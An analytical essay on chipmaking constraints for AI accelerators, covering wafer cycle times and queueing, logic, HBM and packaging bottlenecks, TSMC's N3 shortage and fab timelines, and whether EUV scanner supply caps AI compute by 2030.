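In this example, each wafer is etched for five hours. *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (van Gerven, 2025) puts the typical cycle time for a 2 nm wafer at 120 days.

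Part of the difference comes from moving wafers in groups. A fab usually carries a group of 25 wafers, called a lot, in a sealed box, and each wafer has to wait for the other 24. If one chamber etched the whole lot, one wafer at a time, the lot would spend 125 hours, or about five days, in etching. Doubling the speed of every etch would then save two and a half days of processing, or 2% of the cycle time.

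Scanners have the same problem. Robert Leachman, a Berkeley professor quoted by Semiconductor Engineering, says a wafer lot can spend 45 minutes at a scanner that exposes a wafer every minute, because the lot can't leave until its last wafer has gone through the whole machine.

Other processing, measurement and transport also take time. In a large fab, several hundred overhead vehicles carry boxes of wafers along as much as 10 km of rail. But the largest part of the cycle time is spent waiting for a free tool.

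Some tools process several lots at once, which adds to the waiting. A furnace may hold eight lots and run for up to 12 hours. The fab can hold the first lots until the furnace is full, or start it partly empty and make a lot that arrives a minute later wait for the next run. In a simulation in *FabTime Wafer Fab Cycle Time Tutorial and Queueing Formula Examples* (Chance and Robinson, 2000), always waiting for full batches lengthened cycle time by almost 70% in a lightly loaded factory. It made almost no difference in a very busy one, presumably because batches filled quickly anyway.

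Batches also cause queues at the next tool. If four lots arrive together at a tool that takes 15 minutes per lot, they wait 0, 15, 30 and 45 minutes, or 22.5 minutes on average. This happens even if the tool has enough capacity for all the lots it receives in a day.

The Japanese chipmaker Rapidus plans to process wafers one at a time at every step. Its target cycle time is 50 days, or 15 for urgent lots. It plans to begin mass production in 2027.

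### Little's law

Cycle time, output and the number of wafers in the factory are connected by a simple rule, known as Little's law:

wafers in the factory = output per month × cycle time in months

In Semiconductor Engineering's example, a fab that holds 12,000 lots and processes 4,000 a month has a cycle time of three months. At 25 wafers per lot, the fab makes 100,000 wafers a month and holds 300,000 unfinished ones.

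If the fab cut its cycle time to two months and still started 100,000 wafers a month, it would have only 200,000 in process. The other 100,000 would come out early as a one-time gain, and output would then return to 100,000 a month.

Starting more wafers than a factory can finish lengthens cycle time without raising output. In an example from Chance and Robinson, a factory can finish 500 wafers a week. With 500 wafers in the factory, each takes one week. With 1,500, each takes three weeks, and the factory still finishes 500 a week.

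The law applies to long-run averages, so it can mislead while a fab is increasing production and more wafers enter than leave. TSMC said its days of inventory rose by seven to 87 in the second quarter of 2026, mainly because it was ramping up N2. Inventory includes unfinished wafers, according to the engineering site EmbeddedRelated, but it also includes raw materials and finished goods, so the 87 days don't measure cycle time.

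A long cycle time also makes mistakes more expensive. If the fab doesn't detect a fault in an early etch until it tests the finished wafers, nearly all of the 300,000 wafers in the line could already have it.

### Why queues grow so quickly

A common approximation for the average wait at a single tool is:

wait = processing time × u/(1 − u) × V

Here u is the share of its available time that the tool is busy, and V measures variability. V is 0 if lots arrive at regular intervals and all take the same time to process, and 1 if both the intervals and the processing times vary as much as in the standard model of random arrivals. FabTime (2005) adds the two sources of variation instead of averaging them, which doubles V.

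The table shows the average wait for a one-hour process when V is 1.

| Share of time busy | u/(1 − u) | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 hour |
| 80% | 4 | 4 hours |
| 90% | 9 | 9 hours |
| 95% | 19 | 19 hours |

Raising a tool's utilization from 80% to 95% lets it process 19% more wafers but makes lots wait almost five times as long. The tool sits idle when no lot is waiting, and it can't recover that time later. When several lots arrive together, a tool that is busy 95% of the time has little spare time to clear the queue.

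Queues are much shorter when several tools can do the same job. By a standard formula that Chance and Robinson also give, lots would wait an average of about 40 minutes for ten interchangeable tools that are each busy 90% of the time, compared with nine hours for a single tool that is equally busy. The wait is this short only if all ten tools can run the lot's recipe, so matching chambers to one another shortens queues as well as improving yield. INFICON adds that two slower tools are sometimes better than one fast tool, especially if the fast one is unreliable.

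These formulas simplify a real fab, but they can be useful. *Empirical Evaluation of a Queueing Network Model for Semiconductor Wafer Fabrication* (1988) compared a simple queueing model with a working facility and found that the model's predictions were within about 10% of the observed values. The paper concludes that variability causes the congestion, so making cycle times much shorter requires reducing variability. The main causes of variability include breakdowns, setup changes, batching and delays by staff.

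Fabs typically leave each group of tools idle for about 15% of its available time so that queues don't become too long. The earlier count of 817 chambers didn't include this margin, and adding it raises the count to about 960. An idle etch chamber costs far less than an idle scanner, so it makes sense for a fab to keep more spare capacity in etching and run its scanners closer to their limit.

Reducing variability can also raise output, because a fab can then keep its tools busy more of the time without longer queues. A common target is a cycle time of three times the processing time. In INFICON's example, a fab with high variability can meet this target only if it runs its busiest tools no more than 80% of the time. With less variability, it can run them up to 87% of the time, which yields almost 9% more wafers from the same equipment. INFICON sells software for this purpose and admits that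 the gain may be exaggerated.

TSMC said in July 2026 that it was getting more wafers from its existing fabs by raising productivity. SemiWiki reports that the company uses AI to improve scheduling and equipment efficiency, aiming to raise throughput and shorten cycle times.

### From wafer to accelerator

Fabs often measure cycle time in days per mask layer. Leachman gave an average of 1 to 1.5 days in 2017, and 0.8 for the best fabs. EmbeddedRelated compares several estimates and gives 1 to 2 days. At these rates, a wafer with 70 mask layers would take 70 to 140 days, or 56 at the best fabs. The typical 120 days for 2 nm falls within this range, as do the 14 to 20 weeks (98 to 140 days) that the Semiconductor Industry Association gave for advanced processes in 2021.

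The dies must then be packaged and tested. The research group Epoch AI estimates that an accelerator's logic dies are made about 16 weeks before it ships, and that CoWoS packaging happens about eight weeks before. The HBM is also needed at least eight weeks before shipment. Epoch AI treats all three lags as uncertain ranges.

The 16 weeks probably start when the wafer is finished. Epoch AI estimates the supply of wafers from TSMC's revenue, and a wafer that takes 17 weeks to make couldn't become a packaged accelerator 16 weeks after it enters the fab. On this reading, the whole process takes about 33 weeks, or seven and a half months. A wafer would have to enter the fab by mid-May 2030 to ship in an accelerator that year.

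The lag also affects comparisons of parts supply with accelerator sales. For accelerators made in 2025, Epoch AI counts logic wafers produced from about September 2024 to August 2025. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* likewise assigns each part to the quarter when a manufacturer used it, not the quarter when the accelerator was sold. A forecast that ignores the lag could count new capacity months before any accelerators from it reach customers.

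### Priority lots

A fab can shorten the wait for an urgent lot by moving it to the front of each queue. Chance and Robinson give an example of a tool that can process 12 lots an hour and receives 10. Without priorities, each lot spends an average of 30 minutes there. If one lot in ten has priority, that lot averages 9.5 minutes and the others average 32.3. The overall average is still 30 minutes because the time the urgent lot saves is added to the other nine lots' waits.

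The delay to ordinary lots grows faster as more lots get priority. By FabTime's formula, if a tool is busy 85% of the time, giving priority to 10% of lots makes the others wait about 9% longer, and giving it to 25% makes them wait 27% longer. FabTime recommends keeping priority lots below 10% of the wafers in the fab.

For the most urgent lots, staff hold tools idle in advance so that these lots never have to wait. This delays other lots and also reduces output. If a scanner that handles 75 wafers an hour stands idle for 15 minutes, the fab loses about 19 exposures, and it can't make them up if the scanner was already running at its limit. FabTime advises having no more than one or two of these urgent lots in a fab at a time.

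In FabTime's benchmarks, which come from older fabs, ordinary priority lots take 1.4 to 1.5 times their processing time to finish, and the most urgent lots take 1.15 times. If a 120-day cycle time includes 40 days of processing, an ordinary priority lot would take about 60 days and the most urgent kind 46, so a chip designer could get the first samples of a new accelerator two months sooner. But priority can't speed up volume production in the same way, because most lots in the queue would then be urgent.

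## Which input limits accelerator output

Extra logic wafers add to accelerator output only if there is enough memory and packaging capacity to match. To compare the three inputs, convert each into the number of accelerators it could support:

accelerators per month = the smallest of

- usable logic dies ÷ logic dies per accelerator
- HBM stacks ÷ HBM stacks per accelerator
- packages that the packaging lines can complete

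The input that can support the fewest accelerators is the binding constraint. A little more of it would raise output, while more of the others would not.

Suppose an accelerator, like Rubin, needs two logic dies and eight HBM stacks. Each month its suppliers can provide 5,000 logic wafers with 44 usable dies each, 720,000 HBM stacks, and packaging for 80,000 accelerators. The table shows what happens as the suppliers expand capacity, assuming every package works.

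| Stage | Logic is enough for | HBM is enough for | Packaging is enough for | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 110,000 | 90,000 | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| 50% more packaging | 110,000 | 90,000 | 120,000 | 90,000 |
| Then a third more HBM | 110,000 | 120,000 | 120,000 | 110,000 |

The 50% increase in packaging raises output by only 12.5%, because HBM becomes the limit. After the memory makers expand, logic becomes the limit.

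An input can be expensive without limiting output. HBM could make up much of an accelerator's cost even if there were spare stacks. Prices can also be slow to rise during a shortage when buyers and suppliers have agreed on them in advance, as they have for HBM.

An input can also be sold out without limiting accelerator output. In the first row of the table, TSMC could sell all its spare logic wafers to phone companies, but another wafer still wouldn't produce another accelerator.

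Epoch AI notes that two accelerators can need very different amounts of HBM, packaging and logic, so the number of chips sold doesn't show which input limits production. One designer may be short of memory while another is waiting for packaging.

### Packaging and memory in 2025

Epoch AI estimates that the four largest accelerator designers, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic wafers (those made on 3 to 5 nm-class processes). It concludes that CoWoS and HBM were the main bottlenecks that year.

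Epoch AI estimated the total supply of each input differently:

- **Logic:** It divided TSMC's revenue from each process by an estimated wafer price, then scaled up the result because TSMC makes about 90% of these wafers. This gave 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers.
- **HBM:** It measured supply in dollars, using the memory maker Micron's estimates of a market worth $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. After adjusting for the delay before shipment, it put supply at about $31.6 billion.
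- **CoWoS:** It took outside estimates of TSMC's capacity at the end of each year and assumed steady growth in between. This gave 580,000 to 625,000 packaging wafers.

For demand, it used each company's revenue and average prices to estimate how many accelerators the company sold. It then calculated the inputs those accelerators required, based on die sizes, yields and memory capacities. For Nvidia and AMD, it added the parts and unfinished chips in their inventories. It ran a simulation many times, drawing each uncertain figure at random from a plausible range, to show how far off the final shares might be.

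The 90% shares are weaker evidence of a shortage than they seem. Accelerators are by far the main use for HBM and CoWoS, so these four companies would probably have used most of the supply even if there had been plenty. The rapid expansion of CoWoS capacity is better evidence that customers wanted more. By the estimates Epoch AI uses, it grew nearly fivefold, from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 two years later.

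The 12% share for logic, about 400,000 wafers, is more informative. Doubling accelerator output would have required another 400,000 of the roughly 3 million wafers that went to other products. Even if TSMC had no idle capacity, accelerator designers could have outbid other customers for those wafers. No comparable supply of CoWoS or HBM was going to other products.

### The N3 shortage in 2026

By March 2026, Chiam and colleagues at SemiAnalysis were calling TSMC's N3 wafers one of the biggest constraints on accelerator output, if not the biggest. They estimated that AI products would take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027.

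These shares are consistent with the 12% for 2025 because the figures cover different wafers, products and years. Epoch AI's total includes the 5 nm family as well as N3. In 2025, Nvidia's main accelerators and Amazon's Trainium2 used processes from the 5 nm family, while phones and PCs used most of the N3 wafers. In 2026, Nvidia is moving to N3 with Rubin and Amazon with Trainium3, while Google is sharply increasing production of accelerators that already use N3.

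SemiAnalysis also counts more kinds of chip as AI products, including the general-purpose processors (CPUs) that work alongside accelerators and the chips that connect them. Nvidia's Vera CPU and its newest network switch use N3. TSMC said in July that AI agents were increasing demand for CPUs and that it was working with customers to balance wafer supply between CPUs and accelerators.

AI's room to expand by taking wafers from other products shrinks quickly as its share of wafers grows. At 12%, AI could in principle have expanded more than eightfold by taking all the rest. At 60%, it could expand by about two-thirds, and at 86%, by only 16%. Once AI uses all the wafers, making more AI chips requires increasing the total number of wafers.

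Phones are the main remaining source of N3 wafers for accelerators. Chiam and colleagues estimate that phones will need 437,000 N3 wafers in 2026, and calculate that moving a quarter of these to accelerators would make about 700,000 more Rubins, or about six per wafer. A wafer with room for 64 dies would supply about 14 Rubins, at two dies each, even if only 45% of the dies worked. Chiam and colleagues therefore probably set aside some of the wafers for the CPUs and network chips that go with the Rubins.

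Those 700,000 Rubins would also need 5.6 million HBM stacks, which is what current Rubin shipments use in almost ten months at the rate Nvidia reported in December. Even with wafers moved from phones, HBM could therefore run short before all 700,000 were made.

The 86% forecast for 2027 is less certain than the 2026 estimate because it depends partly on phone makers moving to N2. SemiAnalysis sells the models behind both figures. TSMC's accounts support the general trend, although they don't show N3 wafers by product. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026) reports that high-performance computing, which includes AI and other processors, brought in 68% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, while phones brought in 21%. Phone revenue still rose by 10% from the previous quarter, so AI had not yet displaced phone chips in TSMC's fabs.

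N3 supply isn't completely fixed either. Based on reported revenue shares, TSMC's N3 revenue appears to have risen about 28% between the second and third quarters. Higher prices or delivery timing could explain some of that rise, but TSMC is also getting more N3 wafers from existing fabs by converting 5 nm tools and moving some work between fabs. Chiam and colleagues expected N3 production to exceed the fabs' rated capacity in the second half of the year.

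Conversion can also reduce the supply of some AI chips. Blackwell uses the 5 nm family, so converting a tool can help make more Rubins but fewer Blackwells. SemiAnalysis expected Blackwell to outsell Rubin in 2026.

### How HBM uses up memory wafers

HBM needs about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary DRAM, according to Chiam and colleagues, and the ratio could approach four with HBM4, the generation used in Rubin. Part of the difference comes from the area that vertical connections take up on each die and from stacks that fail during assembly.

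If a gigabyte of HBM takes just under four times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, the wafers used for one Rubin's 288 GB of HBM could have provided about 1,100 GB of ordinary memory. That is enough for about 90 phones with 12 GB each. Memory makers can therefore produce more DRAM wafers in total and still have less capacity left for phones and PCs.

A fall in phone and PC sales would free some of this capacity, but a wafer yields only a quarter to a third as many bits of HBM as of consumer memory. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 25% drop in consumer shipments would release memory equal to nearly 80% of HBM demand in 2026. The same wafers would produce enough HBM to meet only about 20–27% of that demand. Memory makers would also need equipment to make the vertical connections and stack the dies.

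SemiAnalysis expected a smaller drop of 10–15%. By the same calculation, a 10% drop would free enough wafers for about 8–11% of HBM demand. Memory makers had probably already planned for a decline of that size, so it may not provide any extra supply.

Memory makers also have less financial incentive to shift wafers from ordinary DRAM to HBM. HBM used to be more profitable, but during the 2026 shortage the price of ordinary DRAM rose so much that its profit margins matched or even exceeded HBM's. SemiAnalysis therefore expected accelerator designers to have to pay more for extra HBM when they negotiated prices for 2027. This part of the shortage is a business constraint, because the same wafers could be used for either product.

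Each accelerator also uses more memory than before. Nvidia increased HBM capacity by 50% between Blackwell and Rubin, and SemiAnalysis expects Rubin Ultra to have about four times as much as Rubin. If HBM supply doubled while every accelerator needed four times as much, the industry could make only half as many accelerators. Each would be more powerful, so total computing power might still rise.

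### Packaging, lasers and circuit boards

Packaging looked like a less urgent constraint in March 2026 than in 2025. Chiam and colleagues described CoWoS as tight but easing, partly because TSMC was planning its packaging capacity around the supply of N3 wafers. TSMC has little reason to build packaging lines for logic dies it can't make. Other companies, such as ASE and Amkor, can also do some of this work, and Intel's EMIB is an alternative to CoWoS.

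In July, though, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said packaging was so tight that "it limits my customers' growth". He welcomed EMIB because customers who package their chips elsewhere can still buy TSMC's logic wafers, which bring in most of its revenue. Both accounts could be accurate, because if TSMC keeps packaging capacity closely matched to wafer supply, a small increase in wafers or a delay in new packaging lines can make packaging the constraint again.

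TSMC is adding packaging capacity quickly. *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* (Qin and Yang, 2026) describes how the small city of Taibao is becoming one of the world's largest advanced packaging bases. TSMC plans to spend 10–20% of its 2026 investment budget on packaging, testing, mask making and related work, and 70–80% on advanced processes.

Larger packages will use up some of the new capacity. The largest package TSMC now makes in volume covers the area of about five full lithography exposures, and the company is developing packages that cover nine and 14. By area alone, a 300 mm wafer has room for 16 packages of the current size but only five of the 14-exposure size. Each larger package holds more logic and memory, so a forecast has to include how much computing each packaging wafer supports as well as the number of packages. TSMC is also developing CoPoS,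 which replaces the round wafer with a rectangular panel and could waste less space around the edges.

There is less public evidence about other parts. On TSMC's October call, an analyst listed ABF alongside HBM and packaging as a possible constraint, and said that lasers for networking were in short supply. ABF is an insulating film used in the package substrate, the small circuit board beneath the chips. A shortage of substrates could stop a packager from finishing accelerators even if it had enough logic and memory. But the analyst's question doesn't show how large either shortage is.

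If lasers ran short, TSMC could still finish the accelerators, but data centres might have to wait for optical links to connect them into large systems. Optical networking also competes for logic wafers, because Rubin's fastest links use signal-processing chips made on a 3 nm process. TSMC has started production with COUPE, its method of packaging optical components with chips, and Wei expects it to become important over the next few years.

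### Why new fabs take years

Chiam and colleagues attribute the N3 shortage to a lack of clean-room space, the filtered factory floor where the tools stand. In March, they expected TSMC to fall short of demand for two years because it had to finish new buildings before installing more equipment. They say memory makers face the same limit.

After building a new fab's clean room, the company has to install the tools and connect them to power, gases and cooling. Engineers then run test wafers until each step gives acceptable results, after which production rises gradually. Patel's estimate of two to three years covers construction, but it is more accurate in some places than in others.

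TSMC's first fab in Arizona took nearly five years from groundbreaking to production, according to TechPowerUp, compared with about two years for a typical fab in Taiwan. Labour problems and rising costs contributed to the delay.

TSMC has changed the schedule for its second Arizona fab twice. In December 2022 it announced that construction had begun and that 3 nm production would start in 2026 (TSMC, 2022). It later moved the date to 2028. In January 2026 it moved the date up to the second half of 2027 because American customers wanted chips sooner (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production*, 2026). This suggests that TSMC chose at least part of the earlier delay.

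In October, TSMC said it had finished the building, was moving in tools and expected production in the third quarter of 2027. That leaves nine to eleven months for the remaining installation and testing, out of nearly five years in total. So even a fab with a finished clean room can't respond to a sudden increase in demand within a few months.

TSMC is now adding four N3 fabs. 张 gives these dates for the start of production:

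| Fab | Planned start of N3 production |
|---|---|
| New fab in Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 |
| Second fab in Arizona | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Further fab in Tainan | First half of 2028 |
| Second fab in Japan | 2028 |

TSMC announced the additional Tainan fab in October 2026, less than two years before its planned start. It may have prepared the site beforehand, or may be able to build unusually quickly in Taiwan, where it has experienced staff and nearby suppliers.

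A shortage of skilled workers could also limit output. TSMC says it has nearly 20 factories under construction worldwide. 東森美洲電視's *台積電鳳凰城P5動土* (2026) reports that the latest Arizona expansion should create 40,000 construction jobs and 18,000 jobs at TSMC. The company will need engineers to qualify tools in the new N3 fabs while others increase N2 production and prepare A14. It can train more engineers, but they won't immediately have experience starting up a fab.

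More N3 wafers may become available for accelerators before all the new fabs open. TSMC expects to more than double its annual N2 capacity in 2027, so phone makers that switch to N2 will free up N3 wafers. But some of the next accelerators will also use N2, including AMD's MI400 for its main compute dies.

Other companies' fabs could help too. Chiam and colleagues expected the shortage to push some chip designers towards Samsung and Intel. TSMC is also discussing whether it could use capacity at Terafab, Elon Musk's chip factory project, though Wei insists TSMC would have to operate it.

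A designer can't send an N3 design to another company without reworking it, because each process has its own design rules. Wei told analysts in July that choosing a new process, testing designs on it and building up production takes about five years. He has an interest in stressing how hard it is to leave TSMC, and a customer already working with a rival could move sooner. Nvidia and Tesla have given Samsung some work.

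### TSMC's caution about investing

Today's shortage of clean rooms is partly the result of decisions TSMC made years ago. The AI build-out began in late 2022, but TSMC's annual capital spending didn't pass its previous peak until 2025, according to Chiam and colleagues. They say the surge in demand for N3 caught the company "flat-footed".

TSMC also used to stop adding capacity to a process once it reached its planned size. The four new N3 fabs are an exception. TSMC said its total capacity had historically grown by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage each year (박, 2026, *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*). At 7% a year, capacity doubles in about ten years.

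TSMC had reasons to be careful. Wei said in July that he believed every customer was telling the truth about demand, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". For example, three rival chip designers might each sincerely expect to win half of the same market. Together they would order 50% more chips than the market could absorb, and if TSMC built enough factories to fill all the orders, some of that expensive capacity would be unused.

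TSMC has tried to check the forecasts independently. Wei said the company was looking at the progress of customers' data centres, including their locations and the number of racks they needed, to make sure its chips wouldn't end up in storage. TSMC later sent teams to inspect construction and power supply at data centres in the United States, and said in October that the results were good.

TSMC has invested more as its confidence has grown. It spent $40.9 billion in 2025 and in January planned to spend up to $56 billion in 2026, according to Longport (2026). In July it raised the 2026 budget to $60–64 billion. TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* (2026) puts capital spending at around 30% of revenue over the previous three years. TSMC's results and fourth-quarter forecast imply 2026 revenue of about $176 billion, so the new budget is 34–36% of revenue. Most of the increase in spending came from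 revenue growth, and a smaller part from investing a larger share of revenue.

TSMC expects to spend significantly more in 2026–2028 than in the previous three years. Analysts surveyed by Bloomberg expect, on average, that it will spend about $75 billion in 2027, roughly a fifth more than in 2026. Even so, TSMC expects supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026.

In July, TSMC added $100 billion to its planned investment in Arizona, bringing it to $265 billion. In December it announced another $100 billion for its US sites, bringing the total to $365 billion, according to 東森美洲電視. These sums are a poor guide to how soon wafers will arrive. Wei declined to give a firm schedule for the July addition, saying it would depend on the market and customers' needs. TSMC broke ground on its fifth fab in Arizona on 4 December 2026. If construction takes two to three years, production could begin between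 late 2028 and late 2029. If the fab takes as long as the first one did, production won't begin until late 2031.

### The dispute over late tools

At the groundbreaking ceremony, Wei instead attributed the shortage to TSMC's equipment suppliers. He joked that TSMC had invited them because "they did not give us enough tools", according to TechSpot's *TSMC's CEO jokes that chip shortage is the fault of ASML* (2026). He pointed out executives from ASML, Applied Materials and Lam Research in the audience, and told customers to remember their faces and ask them for more wafers. He added more seriously that TSMC was still expanding while its suppliers continued to fall short on deliveries.

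TechSpot takes the speech to mean that tools, not buildings, now limit output. Wei's quoted remarks support the point about tools, but he doesn't say in them that TSMC has enough clean rooms. He also doesn't say which machines are late or how long the delays are.

A shortage of one kind of tool is enough to hold back a fab, because every wafer has to pass through every step. If a new line needs 40 kinds of tool and each independently has a 95% chance of arriving on time, the chance that all 40 do is only 13%. The fab can start with a partial line, but it won't reach full capacity until the last necessary tools arrive. Late etching and deposition tools from Lam and Applied Materials could therefore delay a fab as much as late scanners, even though each machine costs far less.

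According to TechSpot, Applied Materials is reportedly working through a backlog, and ASML is trying to shorten assembly times. A backlog doesn't prove that deliveries are late, because customers often order tools well before they have room for them. Showing that they are late would require comparing the promised delivery date with the day the clean room is ready.

TSMC's public statements have changed over the year:

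- In June, Wei included equipment among several bottlenecks in the AI supply chain, along with power, chip capacity and upstream suppliers, according to Chen (2026), in *TSMC says AI demand is straining entire supply chain, not just chipmakers*.
- In July, chief financial officer Wendell Huang said TSMC worked closely with toolmakers and did not foresee any bottlenecks to its expansion plans.
- In October, Huang described equipment supply as tight.
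- In December, Wei blamed a lack of tools for the shortage of wafers.

The change fits a problem that worsened as more buildings neared completion. But it also reflects different questions, since a company can have enough tools for its planned expansion but too few to expand faster.

TSMC's spending gives some support to the claim that tools are arriving late. *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (Focus Taiwan, 2026) reports that in October the company raised its forecast for 2026 sales growth from slightly above 40% to 44% but left its investment budget unchanged. Its capital spending fell from $15.7 billion in the second quarter to $13.8 billion in the third, while revenue rose by 16%. Slow tool deliveries could explain the drop in spending, but so could the timing of payments for buildings and equipment. TSMC may also have left its budget unchanged because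 in July it had already allowed for the increase.

The N3 construction schedules, however, suggest that tools were not seriously late at these sites. In October, the first new Tainan fab was on schedule, and the second Arizona fab was slightly ahead of its previous schedule even though it was already receiving tools. Serious tool delays should have pushed those dates back. The dates could still slip in 2027, and TSMC may have prioritized these fabs while other projects waited.

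TSMC plans to start moving tools into its third Arizona fab only in September 2027, according to *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026). Tools that arrived today would have to wait until the building was ready. The second fab's clean room is finished, so faster tool deliveries could bring production forward there. Clean-room space can therefore limit production at one site in the same year that tools limit it at another.

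A shortage of clean-room space explains the N3 shortage in early 2026 better than a shortage of tools, since TSMC had few places to put more tools. Tools will probably matter more in 2027 and 2028, as buildings now under construction become ready. ASML has said its current plans will leave some customer demand unmet in both years, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC Keeps 2026 Spending Plan at Up to $64 Billion* (2026).

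Wei's joke also leaves out TSMC's part in the delay. Toolmakers expand when they expect orders, and TSMC was slow to increase its own investment after AI demand took off. Toolmakers now face the same decision about how soon to expand. Some customers have told ASML they are interested in machines for 2029 and 2030 but have not yet placed firm orders.

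## Does chipmaking set a ceiling on AI compute by 2030?

If a lack of tools can hold back TSMC in 2027, it could hold back the whole AI industry later in the decade. Patel argued this in March 2026, and he expects EUV scanners to become the main limit on AI computing power by 2028 or 2029. Companies can build a data centre in under a year and a fab in two to three years, but he thinks ASML and its suppliers will take longer to expand.

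### The calculation

Patel measures AI computing power by the electricity that data centres draw, in gigawatts (GW). He estimates that filling one gigawatt with Rubin accelerators takes about 2 million EUV exposures, including 20 for each 3 nm wafer. He doesn't break down the rest, but TSMC's 5 nm process has roughly 14 EUV layers, which leaves about five exposures for each DRAM wafer:

| Wafers for 1 GW | Number | EUV exposures per wafer | Total exposures |
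|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nm logic | 55,000 | 20 | 1.1 million |
| 5 nm logic | 6,000 | about 14 | 0.1 million |
| DRAM | 170,000 | about 5 | 0.8 million |

Five is also the number of layers that Chen assumed for SK hynix's new scanners, so the total is plausible.

At 75 wafers an hour and 90% uptime, a scanner makes about 591,000 exposures a year (75 × 8,760 × 0.9). Two million exposures would therefore keep 3.4 scanners busy for a year, which Patel rounds up to 3.5.

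He counts 250–300 EUV scanners already installed and expects ASML to ship 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and about 100 a year by 2030. That would bring the total to around 700, enough for 200 GW of new AI chips a year if every scanner were used only for AI chips.

This ceiling is high enough for OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's plan to add a gigawatt a week by 2030, or 52 GW a year, which Patel considers feasible. But Patel thinks Anthropic and Google will each need about as much, and Elon Musk wants to launch 100 GW a year into space, which would bring the total to about 256 GW a year.

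The 200 GW figure is too high for accelerators that ship in 2030. An accelerator ships about 33 weeks after its wafer is started, so the exposures for those chips would happen around January 2030 on average. ASML takes each finished scanner apart in the Netherlands, flies it to the customer and reassembles it there, which takes many months, so a scanner would probably have to leave the factory by mid-2029 to contribute. On ASML's current plans, about 590 scanners would meet that deadline, enough for about 175 GW at Patel's throughput.

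### Do exposures per gigawatt stay the same?

Future accelerators may need more EUV exposures per gigawatt, especially for memory. ASML executives said on the company's July earnings call that newer generations of DRAM use more EUV layers, partly because one EUV exposure can replace several DUV ones (StatementDog, *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, 2026). If DRAM went from five EUV layers to seven, a gigawatt would need almost 2.4 million exposures, and 700 scanners would support 174 GW.

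Newer accelerators also need more memory per logic die. SemiAnalysis expects Rubin Ultra to have about four times as much HBM as Rubin, and according to the interview, it has four logic dies instead of two. If power per logic die stayed the same, each gigawatt would need twice as much HBM. If the number of DRAM wafers per gigawatt also doubled, the ceiling would fall to about 147 GW, although newer DRAM fits more bits on each wafer, which would offset some of the increase.

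Other changes could reduce the number of exposures needed per accelerator. Angled etching can replace some exposures, and better yields produce more accelerators from the same wafers. High-NA scanners, which Patel's total excludes, can print in one exposure what may take an ordinary EUV scanner two or three.

### Faster scanners

Leaving out throughput improvements is the weakest part of Patel's calculation, because most scanners in use in 2030 will be newer and faster than those installed today.

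In April, ASML (2026) raised the rated throughput of its NXE:3800E from 220 to 230 wafers an hour. It also raised the planned rating of the next model, the NXE:3800F, from 250 to 260, and expects that model to help increase capacity around 2028. It expects to reach 330 wafers an hour in 2031, a year later than heise online reported, so few of the fastest scanners could affect AI chips that ship in 2030.

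Newer models are already raising the number of wafers each scanner can process. ASML plans to build 30% more EUV scanners in 2027 than in 2026, but its chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, said on the July call that those scanners would add about 45% more wafer capacity than the 2026 ones. The average scanner shipped in 2027 would therefore process about 12% more wafers than the 2026 average.

If 275 scanners from before 2026 keep exposing 75 wafers an hour, and ASML adds 480 by the end of 2030 that average 125 each, the whole fleet would average about 107 wafers an hour and support almost 320 GW a year, compared with Patel's 200 GW. An average of 125 wafers an hour is realistic for an NXE:3800E at a high dose.

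Fabs can also upgrade their existing scanners. ASML sells upgrades for all of its EUV and immersion models (immersion scanners are its most advanced DUV machines). *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that sales from servicing and upgrades rose from €2.76 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to €3.29 billion in the third. An upgrade needs no new clean room, but Nordqvist points out that the rest of the factory still has to keep pace.

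The gains could also fall short of the ratings, because chipmakers may use a stronger source to raise the dose instead of the speed. At 50 wafers an hour, slightly above Chen's estimate for SK hynix, 700 scanners would support only 138 GW.

### How many scanners can ASML build?

Patel expected ASML to make only a little over 100 EUV scanners a year by the end of the decade, even if its suppliers expanded very aggressively. ASML may reach that number two years earlier. In July, ASML (2026) said it could make about 65 ordinary EUV scanners in 2026, planned 30% more for 2027 and was investigating another 30% for 2028. That comes to about 85 in 2027 and 110 in 2028.

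In July, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said the planned capacity was enough to meet demand, although customers were still revising their forecasts. By October, rising demand had outgrown that capacity, and the company is now looking for ways to exceed its plan for 2028, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026).

The higher output raises the 2030 total less than one might expect. If ASML reaches 110 scanners a year in 2028 and stays there, the industry will have about 755 at the end of 2030, 8% more than Patel assumed. If output keeps growing by 30% a year, it will have about 860, or 23% more. Many of the extra scanners would arrive too late to make chips that ship in 2030.

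Patel expects slow growth because the supply chain is complex. An EUV scanner has four main parts: the light source, made in San Diego; the stage that moves the mask, made in Connecticut; the stage that moves the wafer; and the optics, which come mainly from the German company Zeiss. More than 10,000 suppliers contribute, many of them indirectly.

The optics may be the hardest part to expand. Patel believes each scanner has about 18 mirrors, so making 110 scanners a year would take almost 2,000 mirrors. A small flaw in a mirror's coating or curvature can ruin it. Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss make these mirrors, and training more takes time. *Zeiss races to break ASML's EUV optics bottleneck* (Li, 2026) reports that Zeiss is expanding in Germany to relieve a critical constraint on ASML's output.

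Business decisions have also held output back. ASML's shipments of immersion scanners were low in the first half of 2026 because the company had told Zeiss in 2025 to prepare for far fewer than customers ended up wanting.

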